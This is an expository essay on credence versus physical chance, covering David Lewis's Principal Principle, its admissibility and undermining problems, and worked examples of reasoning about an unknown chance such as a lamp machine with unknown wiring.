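# Degrees of belief and physical probability when the chance of an event is unknown

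## Credence, frequency and chance

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that can measure at least two different things. It can measure how confident somebody is that an event will happen, which philosophers call a credence, or how strongly a physical situation tends to produce that event regardless of what anybody thinks, which they call a chance. The mathematics behind both began in seventeenth-century France with letters between Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal about games of chance. Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its standard axioms in 1933, but neither the letters nor the axioms settled what probabilities measure.

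The difference between credence and chance hardly matters in a casino, because the players know the chances and can match their confidence to them. It matters a good deal when the chances are unknown. For example, nobody knows the chance that life starts on a planet like the young Earth, but people have opinions about that chance and separate opinions about whether life exists beyond Earth.

A sealed machine has a button and a lamp, and pressing the button sometimes lights the lamp. Each press is a trial, meaning one occasion on which an event can occur or fail to occur. We can ask three different questions about the lamp: whether it will light this time, in what share of presses it lights, and what its chance of lighting on a press is. A person can know the answer to one of these while having little idea about the others.

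### Three numbers for one lamp

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Credences are usually illustrated with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the lamp lights and nothing if it stays dark, and Ana would be equally happy to buy or sell it for $70. Then her credence that the lamp will light is 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3 in favour.

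The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined probability as this exchange rate. It works better as a rough measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists the reasons. People may refuse bets or enjoy gambling for its own sake, and a large stake on "I will sleep well tonight" may keep the bettor awake. The prize may also be useless to the winner. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, for a prize of a million pounds. Asking Ana only to name the price she thinks fair, without betting, avoids some of these problems.

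A frequency is the share of actual trials or cases in which the event occurs. If Ana presses the button ten times and the lamp lights on seven of them, the frequency for those ten presses is 0.7. The frequency for tomorrow's presses may be different.

Chance is the physical probability of an outcome in a given setup at a given time. Much of the modern concept comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). In Lewis's example, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying this year depends neither on anybody's opinion nor on whether other atoms like it exist. Strictly, the chance belongs to the whole setup. A "fair coin" is shorthand for a coin, tosser, landing surface and surrounding air that together make the chance of heads 50%.

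An event's chance can also change over time. Lewis imagined someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. She arrives at 11:49, and from then on her chance is 100%.

*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, a philosophical paper on what chance claims mean, argues that they are not just reports of the speaker's own credence. One weather forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8. If each were only describing their own state of mind, both could be right and they would not be disagreeing. They plainly do disagree, so the numbers must be rival answers to a question about something else. The paper identifies the chance with the credence that a perfect reasoner would have after learning everything knowable at the time, and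 does not conclude that it is a physical quantity. Other philosophers deny that there are physical chances at all.

Chance, frequency and credence can all differ for the same coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.5 on every toss, and the coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, a frequency of 0.7. This result is not unusual, since 120 of the 1,024 equally probable sequences of ten tosses, or about 12%, contain exactly seven heads. Suppose also that Ben has heard a false rumour that the coin leans heavily towards heads, and his credence in heads on the next toss is 0.9. Ben is wrong about the coin, but all three values can hold without contradiction.

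Longer runs don't completely close the gap between frequency and chance. In a million tosses, a fair coin has only about one chance in 1,250 of landing heads exactly half the time, and in a million and one tosses it can't, because the number of tosses is odd. Lewis pointed out that if the chance of heads is neither 0 nor 1, every possible frequency has some chance of occurring, which could not be true if chance and frequency were the same.

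### The arithmetic

Under Kolmogorov's basic axioms, no probability is less than 0, and whatever is bound to happen has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if a lamp can glow red (probability 0.3) or green (0.2) but never both, it glows red or green with probability 0.5.

The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. A fair die lands odd with probability 3/6 and below four with probability 3/6, but the faces 1 and 3 belong to both groups, so the probability of "odd or below four" is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6.

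The best-known argument that credences should obey these rules goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose Ana's credences are 0.3 in red and 0.2 in green, but only 0.4 in "red or green". She will then sell a $100 ticket on "red or green" for $40, and buy separate $100 tickets on red and on green for $30 and $20. These trades leave her $10 down. If either colour comes up, she collects $100 and pays out $100; if the lamp stays dark, nobody pays. She therefore loses $10 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose credences obey the axioms.

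Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The probability that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Bayes' theorem follows from this definition and turns a conditional probability round:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B).

In a group of 1,000 people, 10 have an illness. A test is positive for 9 of them and, wrongly, for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 positive results, 9 come from ill people, so the probability of illness given a positive result is 9/108, or about 8.3%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108. Most people first guess a far higher number because they confuse this probability with the share of ill people who test positive, which is 90%.

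The theorem matters so much for credence because of a rule about learning, which philosophers call conditionalizing. If someone becomes certain of B and nothing else, her new credence in A should equal her earlier credence in A given B. A doctor whose credence that a patient is ill is 0.01 (her prior) should raise it to about 0.083 (her posterior) when she learns of a positive result.

This arithmetic works for credences, headcounts and shares of a field's area alike, so obeying the axioms does not show what kind of quantity something is. The only starting values the axioms supply are 1 for what must happen and 0 for what cannot. Others, such as the doctor's 0.01, have to come from somewhere else.

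### What a chance might be

Suppose the lamp has a 0.2 chance of lighting. Philosophers have four main accounts of what makes this true, and each has problems.

The simplest account identifies the chance of an event with its actual frequency. In 1876, John Venn wrote of the proportions of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This account makes chances easy to find out, but it has odd consequences. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no defined chance of landing heads, although it has a diameter even if nobody measures it. A coin tossed only once has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape, and any coin tossed an odd number of times in total is biased, because it can't land heads exactly half the time.

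The coin in the drain is an example of what philosophers call the problem of the single case. A particular election or assassination happens only once. So does the universe, and some cosmologists think it was a matter of chance whether it would be open or closed. If Ana's machine burns out after one press, the frequency is 0 or 1, but it still seems sensible to ask what the chance was.

Counting also produces numbers where no chance seems to be involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups its author with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Half of the group's members are under seven feet tall, but it would be bizarre to conclude that his probability of being under seven feet is 1/2. Even sensible groups give conflicting numbers, since a man's probability of living to 80 differs depending on whether one counts men, non-smokers or philosophy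 professors.

Some frequentists, von Mises among them, therefore defined chance as the value at which the frequency would settle if the trials went on forever. On this definition the burnt-out machine has a chance again, but only if we imagine that its button survives infinitely many presses. Lewis objected that there is no single sequence that would result. Countless sequences might result, with different frequencies, and a fair coin could in principle land heads every time.

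The order of the results also affects the limiting frequency. The limiting frequency of even numbers among the whole numbers is a half in their usual order, but a quarter if they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place. Von Mises accepted that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". By the same reasoning, it has no meaning for a million people, since a million is still finite.

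In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Jer Steeger (2022) defends the appeal to the long run by treating a limiting frequency as an approximate description of the roughly stable frequencies in real, finite runs of trials. Similarly, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3 divided by the radius, which shrinks towards 0 as the sphere grows, so 0 is a good approximation for very large spheres even if no infinite sphere exists. This removes the need for endless button-pressing. But it makes probabilities descriptions of the world, when people had hoped they would be something in the world, and a machine that works only once has no stable frequency to approximate.

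Propensity accounts instead treat chance as a disposition of the physical setup, somewhat as fragility is a disposition of glass. Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", which he compared to a man's habit. Karl Popper revived the idea in 1957 because quantum mechanics seemed to need single-case probabilities, such as a radium atom's probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In Popper's early version, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. In Ronald Giere's version, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three on this throw. Giere's version applies directly to the single case but does not explain how chances are linked to frequencies.

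Critics complain that the word "propensity" names physical chance without explaining it. Paul Humphreys raised a sharper problem in 1985. An ill patient has some propensity to test positive, and Bayes' theorem also gives a probability that a patient who tests positive is ill. But a positive result has no propensity to have come from an ill patient, because the result doesn't cause the illness. So perhaps propensities are not probabilities.

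*Propensities and pragmatism* accepts this conclusion and returns to Peirce for a notion of propensity that does not need the identification. Wolfgang Schwarz resists it, arguing that each setup has its own probabilities for all of its outcomes and that we can take ratios of them. For example, the propensity of a die toss to give a two, conditional on an even number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2. Similarly, "ill, given positive" is a ratio within the setup "pick a person and test them" and involves no backward causation. This approach is probably enough for cases involving buttons and lamps.

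Lewis later proposed a best-system account, which tries to derive chances from actual events without simply counting them. On this account, chances are the probabilities in the laws of whichever theory best summarises everything that ever happens. The best theory is the one that best balances simplicity, strength (how much it covers) and fit (how probable it makes the actual history). A list of every coin toss is strong but far too long, while "Each toss has a 50% chance of heads" is short and fits well. A rare atom that decays only once can have a chance between 0 and 1, because the law that covers it also covers many other atoms. The best theory has no law about the Eiffel Tower group, since such a law would add length and almost no information.

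What counts as the best balance may depend partly on human psychology. Lewis shared this worry, but hoped that the facts would leave one clear winner. His account also inherits a deeper difficulty from frequentism. Nine heads in ten tosses is compatible with any chance strictly between 0 and 1, and the history of the universe is also just one run of events. If that run happened to be unrepresentative, the best summary of it would seem to give the wrong chances. On Lewis's account this is impossible, because the chances are simply those that the best summary gives.

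Philosophers have not settled on any of the four accounts. The choice matters less than one might expect for someone trying to learn an unknown chance, because every account except the one that equates chance with actual frequency allows a coin with a 0.5 chance of heads to land heads seven times in ten tosses.

### How common and how probable

The question "How common is life on other planets?" is about a frequency, the share of planets in the galaxy that have life. That share has a definite value even though nobody knows it. The similar-sounding question "How probable is life on another planet?", if it is about chance, concerns what the conditions on a planet tend to produce.

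The frequency of an event can differ from its chance by luck alone. If each of ten planets has a 0.3 chance of developing life, independently of the others, the share with life will be exactly 0.3 only about 27% of the time.

The share of planets that develop life can also differ from each planet's chance of developing it because the planets are not alike. If five of ten planets are certain to develop life and the other five cannot, the share is 0.5, but each planet's chance is either 1 or 0. A census of the galaxy would be excellent evidence about the chances, but researchers would still have to work out which planets were similar enough to count as trials of the same kind.

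A chance per trial is undefined until someone specifies the trial, which could be one planet over its whole history or one planet over a million years. A constant chance of 0.001 per million years, independent from one period to the next, gives a chance of about 0.63 that the event happens at least once in a billion years. One person who quotes 0.001 and another who quotes 0.63 may therefore agree completely about the planet.

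### "Bayesian" and "frequentist"

"Frequentism" and "Bayesianism" can each name a view about what probability is or a school of statistics, and arguments go wrong when people switch between these uses. As a view about probability, frequentism identifies it with actual or hypothetical frequency, while Bayesianism identifies it with credence. In statistics, Bayesians start from a prior and use the data to compute a posterior with Bayes' theorem. Frequentists choose procedures, such as significance tests and confidence intervals, by how often those procedures would go wrong in repeated use.

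A person's view of probability does not determine which methods she uses. A physicist who thinks that chances are propensities can consistently run a significance test. People with any view of probability can use Bayes' theorem, and the calculation with the 1,000 patients used only headcounts. Lewis called himself a subjectivist and put credence at the centre of his theory, but he argued in the same paper that subjectivists should also believe in objective chance.

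## How beliefs about a chance fix belief in the event

A subjectivist who also believes in chances has to explain how degrees of belief should relate to them. Lewis worked this out by asking four questions about a coin. He offered no proof of his answers and hoped readers would find them obviously right.

### Four questions about a coin

Somebody will toss a coin at noon. Ana is sure that its chance of heads is 50%, and she has no other relevant information. Her credence in heads should be 50%.

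Suppose Ana then receives evidence that seems to favour heads: the coin's centre of mass is out of place, it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. If she remains sure that the chance is 50%, Lewis still says that her degree of belief in heads at noon should be 50%. The earlier tosses bear on the noon toss only because they are evidence about the chance, and her belief about the chance has not changed.

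Ana is probably wrong to refuse. Lewis allowed for this, and compared the case to a moral code under which no one should rob, but anyone who does should rob only the rich. Even if Ana's opinion of the chance is a bad one, we can ask what she should expect of the toss given that opinion.

That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells Ana that the coin landed heads. She is as sure as ever that the chance just before noon was 50%, but her credence in heads should now be far higher, because the report is direct evidence about the outcome. If the witness reports tosses correctly 95% of the time, Ana's credence should be 95%, by Bayes' theorem. Even a vaguer report, that the noon toss was one of ten, nine of which landed heads, would raise it to 90%.

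Finally, suppose it is still morning and Ana is unsure of the chance. She divides her credence among three chance hypotheses, which are propositions that each give the chance a particular value.

| Chance of heads | Ana's credence that this is the chance | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 35% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 40.8% |
| Total | 100% | 62% |

Ana's credence in heads should be 62%, the sum of the products, even though she is certain that the chance of heads is not 62%. If she learned that the chance was 35%, her credence should drop to 35%, but until then she has to allow for all three possibilities.

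### The Principal Principle

Lewis generalised these answers into a rule that he called the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance:

C(A given X and E) = x.

A is an outcome, such as a coin landing heads at noon. X is the hypothesis that the chance of A at a certain time is x, where x is any number from 0 to 1. E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time, which means roughly that it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. C is a reasonable initial credence function, the credences a reasonable person might start with before having any evidence.

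The rule is stated for a person with no evidence because applying it to current credences can lead to contradiction, as Meacham (2010) explains in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*. Suppose that Ana has watched the coin land heads, so her current credence in heads is 1. It stays at 1 if she supposes that the chance before noon was 50%. A rule that set this conditional credence at 50% would therefore contradict the laws of probability. The conflict disappears if the rule applies only to her starting credences and she then conditionalizes on what she saw. Lewis himself inadvertently used the faulty version in a 1994 paper.

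The 62% answer follows from the principle in two steps. Suppose that exactly one of the chance hypotheses X₁, X₂ and X₃ is true. Heads can then occur in three ways that exclude one another: with X₁ true, with X₂ true or with X₃ true. The addition rule and the definition of conditional probability therefore give

C(A) = C(A given X₁) × C(X₁) + C(A given X₂) × C(X₂) + C(A given X₃) × C(X₃).

By the Principal Principle, each conditional credence equals the chance in its hypothesis, so

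C(A) = x₁ × C(X₁) + x₂ × C(X₂) + x₃ × C(X₃).

The right-hand side is the expected chance, which is the average of the possible chances, each weighted by the credence that it is the true one. Here C can also stand for Ana's current credences, as long as all her evidence is admissible. If the chance could take any value in a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

The averaging rule is weaker than the principle behind it. Suppose Ben thinks the chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with credence 0.5 in each, so the expected chance is 0.5. His credence in heads is 0.8 on the supposition that the chance is 0.2, and 0.2 on the supposition that it is 0.8. His overall credence in heads is still 0.5, so he satisfies the averaging rule for this toss. But if he learned that the chance was 0.2, for example, his credence in heads would wrongly rise to 0.8.

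*Chance as a Guide to Life* defends a version of Lewis's principle by arguing that it follows from a rule about choice, combined with modest assumptions about preference. The rule is to choose the action with the higher known chance of the better outcome. For example, suppose that a bet on heavy rain next month and a bet against it each cost $5 and pay $10, and that the chance of heavy rain is known to be above 0.5. Under the rule, anyone who prefers more money should bet on the rain.

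Credences that ignore known chances lead to bad bets. Suppose Ana is sure that a coin is fair but has credence 0.7 in heads. She would rather bet on heads than bet, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 60% of the balls are red. She would be choosing what she knows to be the smaller chance of winning. This won't persuade someone who doubts that there are chances, but it shows what someone who believes in them would give up by ignoring the principle.

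### Probabilities of probabilities

Ana's 27% is a probability that a probability is 50%. *The Double Life of Probability* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2017) traces objections to such probabilities to the middle of the twentieth century. I. J. Good and David Miller thought that they led to inconsistency, and Leonard Savage objected to an "endless hierarchy" of them.

The regress starts from the thought that if Ana is unsure of her probability for heads, she needs a second probability to measure how sure she is. But she may be unsure of that one too, so she needs a third, and so on. It seems she will never reach a number she can bet with.

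This argument assumes that "probability" means the same thing at every step. Lewis called a credence about a chance a hybrid, and avoided the phrase "second-order probability" because it suggests one kind of probability applied to itself. Ana's 27% is a credence, and the 50% is a chance. She is unsure about the coin, just as she might be unsure how much it weighs, and nobody thinks a credence about a weight starts a regress. Her credences about the chance also combine into a single credence in heads, so she has a number to bet with.

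Ana might also be unsure what her own credences are, but her uncertainty about the coin doesn't create that problem. The reply depends on accepting both credences and chances. Someone who accepts only credences has to find another meaning for "the probability that the probability is 50%".

The charge of inconsistency comes instead from replacing x, which stands for a number in Lewis's formula, with the phrase "the chance of heads". X then becomes the proposition that the chance of heads equals the chance of heads, which is trivially true. Supposing a trivial truth doesn't change a credence, so the formula seems to imply that Ana's credence in heads must equal the actual chance of heads. If the coin is fair, she would have to be 50% confident of heads even if she had no reason to think it fair.

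Lewis called this absurd and explained why the substitution is a fallacy. Nine is nine in every possible world, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there had to be nine planets, because "the number of planets" (nine, when Lewis wrote) picks out different numbers in different worlds. "The chance of heads" also varies between worlds in this way, while 0.5 is the same number in all of them.

The Principal Principle connects a person's credence in an event to their credences about its chance, but it does not require that credence to equal the true, unknown chance. If the chance of heads is 35%, Ana's credence of 62% is 27 percentage points too high, but she has not violated the principle. Whether her credences about the chance are reasonable depends on her evidence.

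### Admissible evidence

Lewis described admissible evidence as information that affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about the outcome's chance. He compared it to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case against a suspect once we know he fired the gun.

He thought two kinds of information were generally admissible. One is about the past, including earlier tosses and every detail of the coin and its surroundings. The other is about how chances depend on circumstances, for example that any coin with a certain structure is fair. According to *Chance as a Guide to Life*, the news that it rained for the last three days is admissible evidence about rain tomorrow, but the news that everyone will be carrying umbrellas tomorrow is not.

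Information about chances can itself be inadmissible. In Lewis's labyrinth, the walker's chance of success falls to 26% by 11:30. If someone with foresight tells her this at 11:00, her credence that she will succeed should drop to 26% then, because she has learned that she will take some bad turns.

The principle depends on which evidence counts as admissible. Some evidence must be, or the principle would never apply to a person who knew anything. But if all evidence were admissible, the principle would contradict itself, since Ana could know both that the chance of heads was 50% and that the coin landed heads, and would have to be both certain of heads and 50% confident in it. Lewis nevertheless wrote that he had "no definition of admissibility to offer". *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) describes what he gave instead as a heuristic with examples.

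Meacham finds this puzzling at first, because Lewis's theory supplies a definition of admissible evidence. A complete history of the world up to the toss, combined with a complete theory of how chances depend on history, fixes the chance of heads but leaves open how the coin will land. Given a chance hypothesis, evidence is admissible if it keeps or rules out each such combination as a whole. It is inadmissible if it rules out only some of the futures that a combination leaves open, because it then contains some information about what happens next.

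Lewis did not settle on this, for two reasons. If time travel or genuine prophecy is possible, the past may contain information about the future, so information about the past can't be assumed to be admissible. He also worried that chances might depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, in which case information about the chances might itself be inadmissible.

Crystal balls threaten the principle less than they seem to. Suppose an infallible ball shows heads an hour before the toss. The history of the world up to that moment then guarantees heads, so Meacham argues that the chance of heads was 1, not 50%. Ana can therefore be certain of heads and still obey the principle.

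Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, prefer to drop the notion of admissibility. They start from the common view that admissible evidence must leave the credence in an outcome unchanged once the chance is given. With a fair six-sided die, the chance of "four or five" is 1/3, and it is still 1/3 given that the number is odd. But if the players reroll every six, five equally probable results remain, and the chance of "four or five" rises to 2/5. No partial information about the result leaves it at 2/5, because if only two, three or four results are still possible, the new probability is a fraction with that number as its denominator and cannot equal 2/5.

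The same happens whenever the number of equally probable possibilities is prime, and Wroński and colleagues find it strange that the existence of admissible evidence should depend on this. It is strange, but the reason may be that the example's only possibilities are the results of a single throw. Lewis's admissible evidence was mostly about what happened beforehand. If the possibilities also include how the die landed yesterday, Ana can learn that yesterday's result was odd and keep her credence at 2/5.

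### Chances that undermine themselves

The most serious objection to the principle arises from the possibility that chances depend on the future. It affects accounts on which chances depend on everything that ever happens, such as Lewis's own best-system account.

Suppose a universe's whole history consists of ten coin tosses, and the chance of heads is the share of tosses that land heads. If five land heads, the chance is 0.5, so before the first toss the chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. But if all ten landed heads, the chance of heads would be 1, so anyone who supposes that it is 0.5 should have no credence in ten heads. The Principal Principle nevertheless requires her to have a credence of 1/1,024. Philosophers call this problem undermining, because the chances give some probability to a future in which they would have been different.

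Lewis saw the difficulty in 1980 and later called it the "big bad bug" in his view of the world. Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, and Lewis himself in the same year put forward a replacement, the New Principle. It sets the credence in A, given a theory of chance T, equal to the chance that T assigns to A *on the condition that T is true*:

C(A given T) = Ch(A given T), where Ch is the chance according to T.

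In the ten-toss universe, T amounts to "exactly five tosses land heads". Conditional on T, the chance of ten heads is 0, so the contradiction disappears. The chance of heads on the first toss is still 0.5, so the two principles agree in simple cases.

The old and new principles differ slightly in other cases. With ten tosses, five of them heads, the old principle gives a credence of 0.25 that the first two tosses both land heads. The new one gives 5/10 × 4/9, or about 0.22, because a head on the first toss leaves only four heads among the other nine tosses. With a million tosses, half of them heads, the new figure is about 0.24999975. In a universe as large as ours, the correction would usually be far too small to notice.

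Dziurosz-Serafinowicz explains the change by comparing two kinds of expert. We trust an eyewitness to a crime because she has information we lack. We trust a mental health expert at a trial because she is good at judging evidence, even if we have to supply it. The old principle treats chance like the eyewitness and the new one treats it like the mental health expert, with the truth of T as part of the evidence we supply.

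Some philosophers think the repair is unnecessary, and others think it fails. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* rejects an assumption behind the problem, namely that using a theory of chance to guide credence means conditionalizing on that theory. In *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, Finn (2014) argues that Lewis misdiagnosed the source of the trouble and never removed it. Gordon Belot finds it much harder than one might expect to reduce chances to patterns of events without running into such difficulties.

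Someone who thinks chances are propensities need not take a side in this dispute. If the chance of heads is a disposition of the coin and its surroundings, a fair coin can land heads ten times and still be fair, so Ana can suppose that the chance is 0.5 and keep a credence of 1/1,024 in ten heads. The objection therefore counts at least as much against pattern-based accounts of chance as against the principle.

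### Lucky and the lottery

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio raise another objection in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, each with a different owner, and that before the draw we give the name "Lucky" to whoever will in fact win. Each owner has a 0.001 chance of winning, so Lucky's chance seems to be 0.001. By the Principal Principle, our credence that Lucky will win should also be 0.001. But we are certain that Lucky will win, because that is how we chose the name.

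The philosopher Anna Mahtani concludes that the principle needs revising. Anyone who understands the name can know that Lucky wins without investigating the lottery, so this is an a priori truth. Mahtani proposes matching credences to the chances conditional on all a priori truths. Conditional on those truths, Lucky's chance of winning is 1.

Mahtani recognises that this revision seems to prove too much. "The coin lands heads if and only if it actually lands heads" is also an a priori truth. On Mahtani's view, the claim that the coin *actually* lands heads already has a chance of 1 or 0 before the toss, because "actually" refers to how things in fact turn out. Conditional on the a priori truth, "the coin lands heads" must then also have a chance of 1 or 0, and knowing that a coin is fair would no longer be a reason to be 50% confident that it lands heads. One can avoid this result by insisting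 that before the toss it is still open whether the coin actually lands heads.

A simpler response is to keep Lewis's principle as it is and clarify what "Lucky will win" means. If "Lucky" refers to a particular person, say the owner of ticket 417, that person's chance of winning is 0.001, and someone who doesn't know the result should have credence 0.001 that the owner of ticket 417 will win. If the sentence means that whoever wins will win, the chance and the credence are both 1. The two match on either reading, and the puzzle comes from taking the chance from one reading and the credence from the other.

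The same argument can be made without mentioning chances. Our credence that any given owner will win is 0.001, and Lucky is one of the owners, so our credence that Lucky will win would also have to be 0.001. This suggests that the problem comes from the name and has little to do with the link between credence and chance.

### Whether credences can satisfy the principle

A rule of rationality is not much use if no possible credences obey it. Wroński and colleagues point out that philosophers debated the Principal Principle for decades with few attempts to check whether any credences do obey it. They add that, as far as they know, Lewis never gave an example of a credence function that satisfies it.

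They give one with three possible worlds, *a*, *b* and *c*, to which a person assigns credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Worlds *a* and *b* share one set of chances, under which *a* has a chance of 1/3 and *b* has a chance of 2/3. In world *c*, the chance of *c* is 1. Conditional on the first set of chances being correct, her credence in *a* is 1/7 divided by 3/7, which is 1/3, as the principle requires. Her conditional credences in *b* and *c* match their chances in the same way.

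Their main theorem is more general. It covers any credences about outcomes and any list of rival chance hypotheses, even a countably infinite one. A person can keep the original credences and add credences about the hypotheses, while obeying the principle, if for each hypothesis, multiplying all its chances by some positive constant makes them no higher than the corresponding credences. This requires the chance to be 0 wherever the credence is 0. With finitely many outcomes, that is the only requirement.

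The result is weaker than it may sound, because the listed hypotheses need not take up all of the person's credence. Suppose Ben has credence 0.9 in heads and considers the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.3. He can obey the principle by giving each hypothesis a credence of 0.05 and the remaining 0.9 to other possibilities, provided his credence in heads conditional on these is about 0.956. If he were certain that one of the two hypotheses was true, his credence in heads would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so it could not be 0.9.

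The theorem also bears on undermining. In the ten-toss universe, if each toss has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, the chance of exactly five heads is 252/1,024, or about 25%. If the chance of heads is the share of tosses that land heads, the hypothesis that this chance is 0.5 assigns itself only about a 25% chance of being true. Philosophers call such chances modest. Richard Pettigrew had shown that credences can satisfy the original principle only if the chances are immodest, meaning that they assign themselves a chance of 1.

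Wroński and colleagues show that credences about ordinary outcomes can match modest chances if we add the chance hypotheses as propositions to which the chances assign no value. This helps only those who think that "the chance is 0.5" and "exactly five of ten tosses land heads" are different claims. For someone who identifies the chance with the share of heads, they are the same claim, and the chances already assign it a value of about 25%.

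## Why credence can be middling when the chance is near zero or one

Ana was 62% confident of heads while certain that the chance of heads was not 62%. By the same averaging, someone can be 50% confident of an event whose chance she knows is very close to either 0 or 1.

Suppose a technician has wired the lamp machine in one of two ways. Each press has a 0.999 chance of lighting the lamp with the good wiring and a 0.001 chance with the bad wiring. The wiring never changes, and one press has no effect on the next. Ana knows all this, but she can't see inside the machine, and her credence in each wiring is 0.5.

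### The argument and its premises

Ana's credence that the lamp will light on the first press follows from three premises:

1. The chance that it will light is either 0.001 or 0.999.
2. Ana's evidence favours neither value, so she has credence 0.5 in each.
3. Her credence that the lamp will light should equal the expected chance.

The expected chance is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999, which is 0.5. So Ana should be 50% confident that the lamp will light, even though she is certain that the chance is not 50%.

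To be sure that the chance is extreme, Ana needs evidence that the machine behaves consistently, but she doesn't need evidence of how it behaves. People often have the first kind of evidence without the second. Someone with an unlabelled key, for example, knows that it will open a given lock either nearly every time or never, even if she has no idea which. The premise also assumes that there are physical chances. Someone who rejects them could still be 0.999 confident of light given good wiring and 0.001 confident given bad wiring, and she would reach the same answer.

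Not knowing which wiring the machine has is not enough to justify equal credence in the two. If Ana learned that the technician wires four machines in five correctly, her credence in the good wiring should be 0.8, and her credence in light would be 0.7994. If her credence in the good wiring is *q*, the expected chance of light is 0.001 + 0.998*q*, which is close to *q*, so Ana is undecided about the lamp only because she is undecided about the wiring.

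The last premise comes from the Principal Principle, so it holds only if Ana has no inadmissible evidence.

### Two presses and two tosses

Ben is about to toss a coin that he knows is fair. His credence in heads is 0.5, the same as Ana's credence in light, but they should make very different predictions about repeated trials.

| Prediction | Ana's machine (light) | Ben's coin (heads) |
|---|---|---|
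| Success on the first trial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success on the second trial, after success on the first | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Two successes running | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| One success and one failure, in either order | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Ten successes running | 0.495 | 0.001 |

If the wiring is good, the chance of two lights running is 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.998001. If it is bad, the chance is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. Ana's credence in two lights is the average of these, about 0.499.

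Seeing the lamp light once raises her credence in the good wiring from 0.5 to 0.999, by Bayes' theorem. Her credence that the lamp will light again is then 0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.998. Ben learns nothing about his coin from one head, because he already knew the chance.

Ana's credence in two lights is her credence in the first, 0.5, times her credence in the second given the first, 0.998, which gives 0.499. A common mistake is to multiply the single-trial credences, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she did this, she would be willing to accept $25 for a ticket that pays $100 on two lights, when her own credences make it worth $49.90.

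Lewis showed that chances can be multiplied if the chance of each outcome would be the same however the earlier trials had gone. The lamp meets this condition under either wiring, so Ana can multiply the chances within each chance hypothesis and then average the results. She would get the wrong answer if she averaged first and then multiplied.

The trouble arises because the two presses share an unknown chance. Suppose instead that there are two machines, each wired according to its own fair coin toss. Ana's credence that both will light on their first press is then 0.25, even though each machine's chance of lighting is near zero or one, because seeing one machine light would give her no evidence about the other.

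### How much of the uncertainty is ignorance

Statisticians often measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction by its variance. If *m* is the credence that the event will happen, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). It reaches its highest value, 0.25, when *m* is 0.5, and falls to 0 when *m* is 0 or 1. Ana and Ben therefore have equal variances for a single trial. But when *m* is an expected chance, the variance splits into two parts:

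*m*(1 − *m*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*).

Here *p* is the unknown chance, and E means an average weighted by credence in the possible values of *p*. Var(*p*) is the variance of the chance, the average squared distance between *p* and *m*. The formula holds because the first part equals *m* − E[*p*²] and the second equals E[*p*²] − *m*², which add up to *m* − *m*².

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after someone learned the chance. The second part comes from not knowing the chance. For Ana's machine, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.000999 under either wiring, and both possible chances are 0.499 away from 0.5, so

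0.25 = 0.000999 + 0.249001.

More than 99% of Ana's uncertainty comes from not knowing the chance. Ben knows the chance, so his uncertainty splits into 0.25 from the randomness of the event and 0 from ignorance of the chance. If the two wirings gave chances of 0.4 and 0.6, Ana's split would be 0.24 from randomness and 0.01 from ignorance, much closer to Ben's.

Ana's credence in two lights is E[*p*²], which equals *m*² + Var(*p*), or 0.25 + 0.249. Multiplying her single-trial credences gives only *m*². So when two trials share an unknown chance, multiplying always underestimates the credence in two successes, by exactly the variance of the chance.

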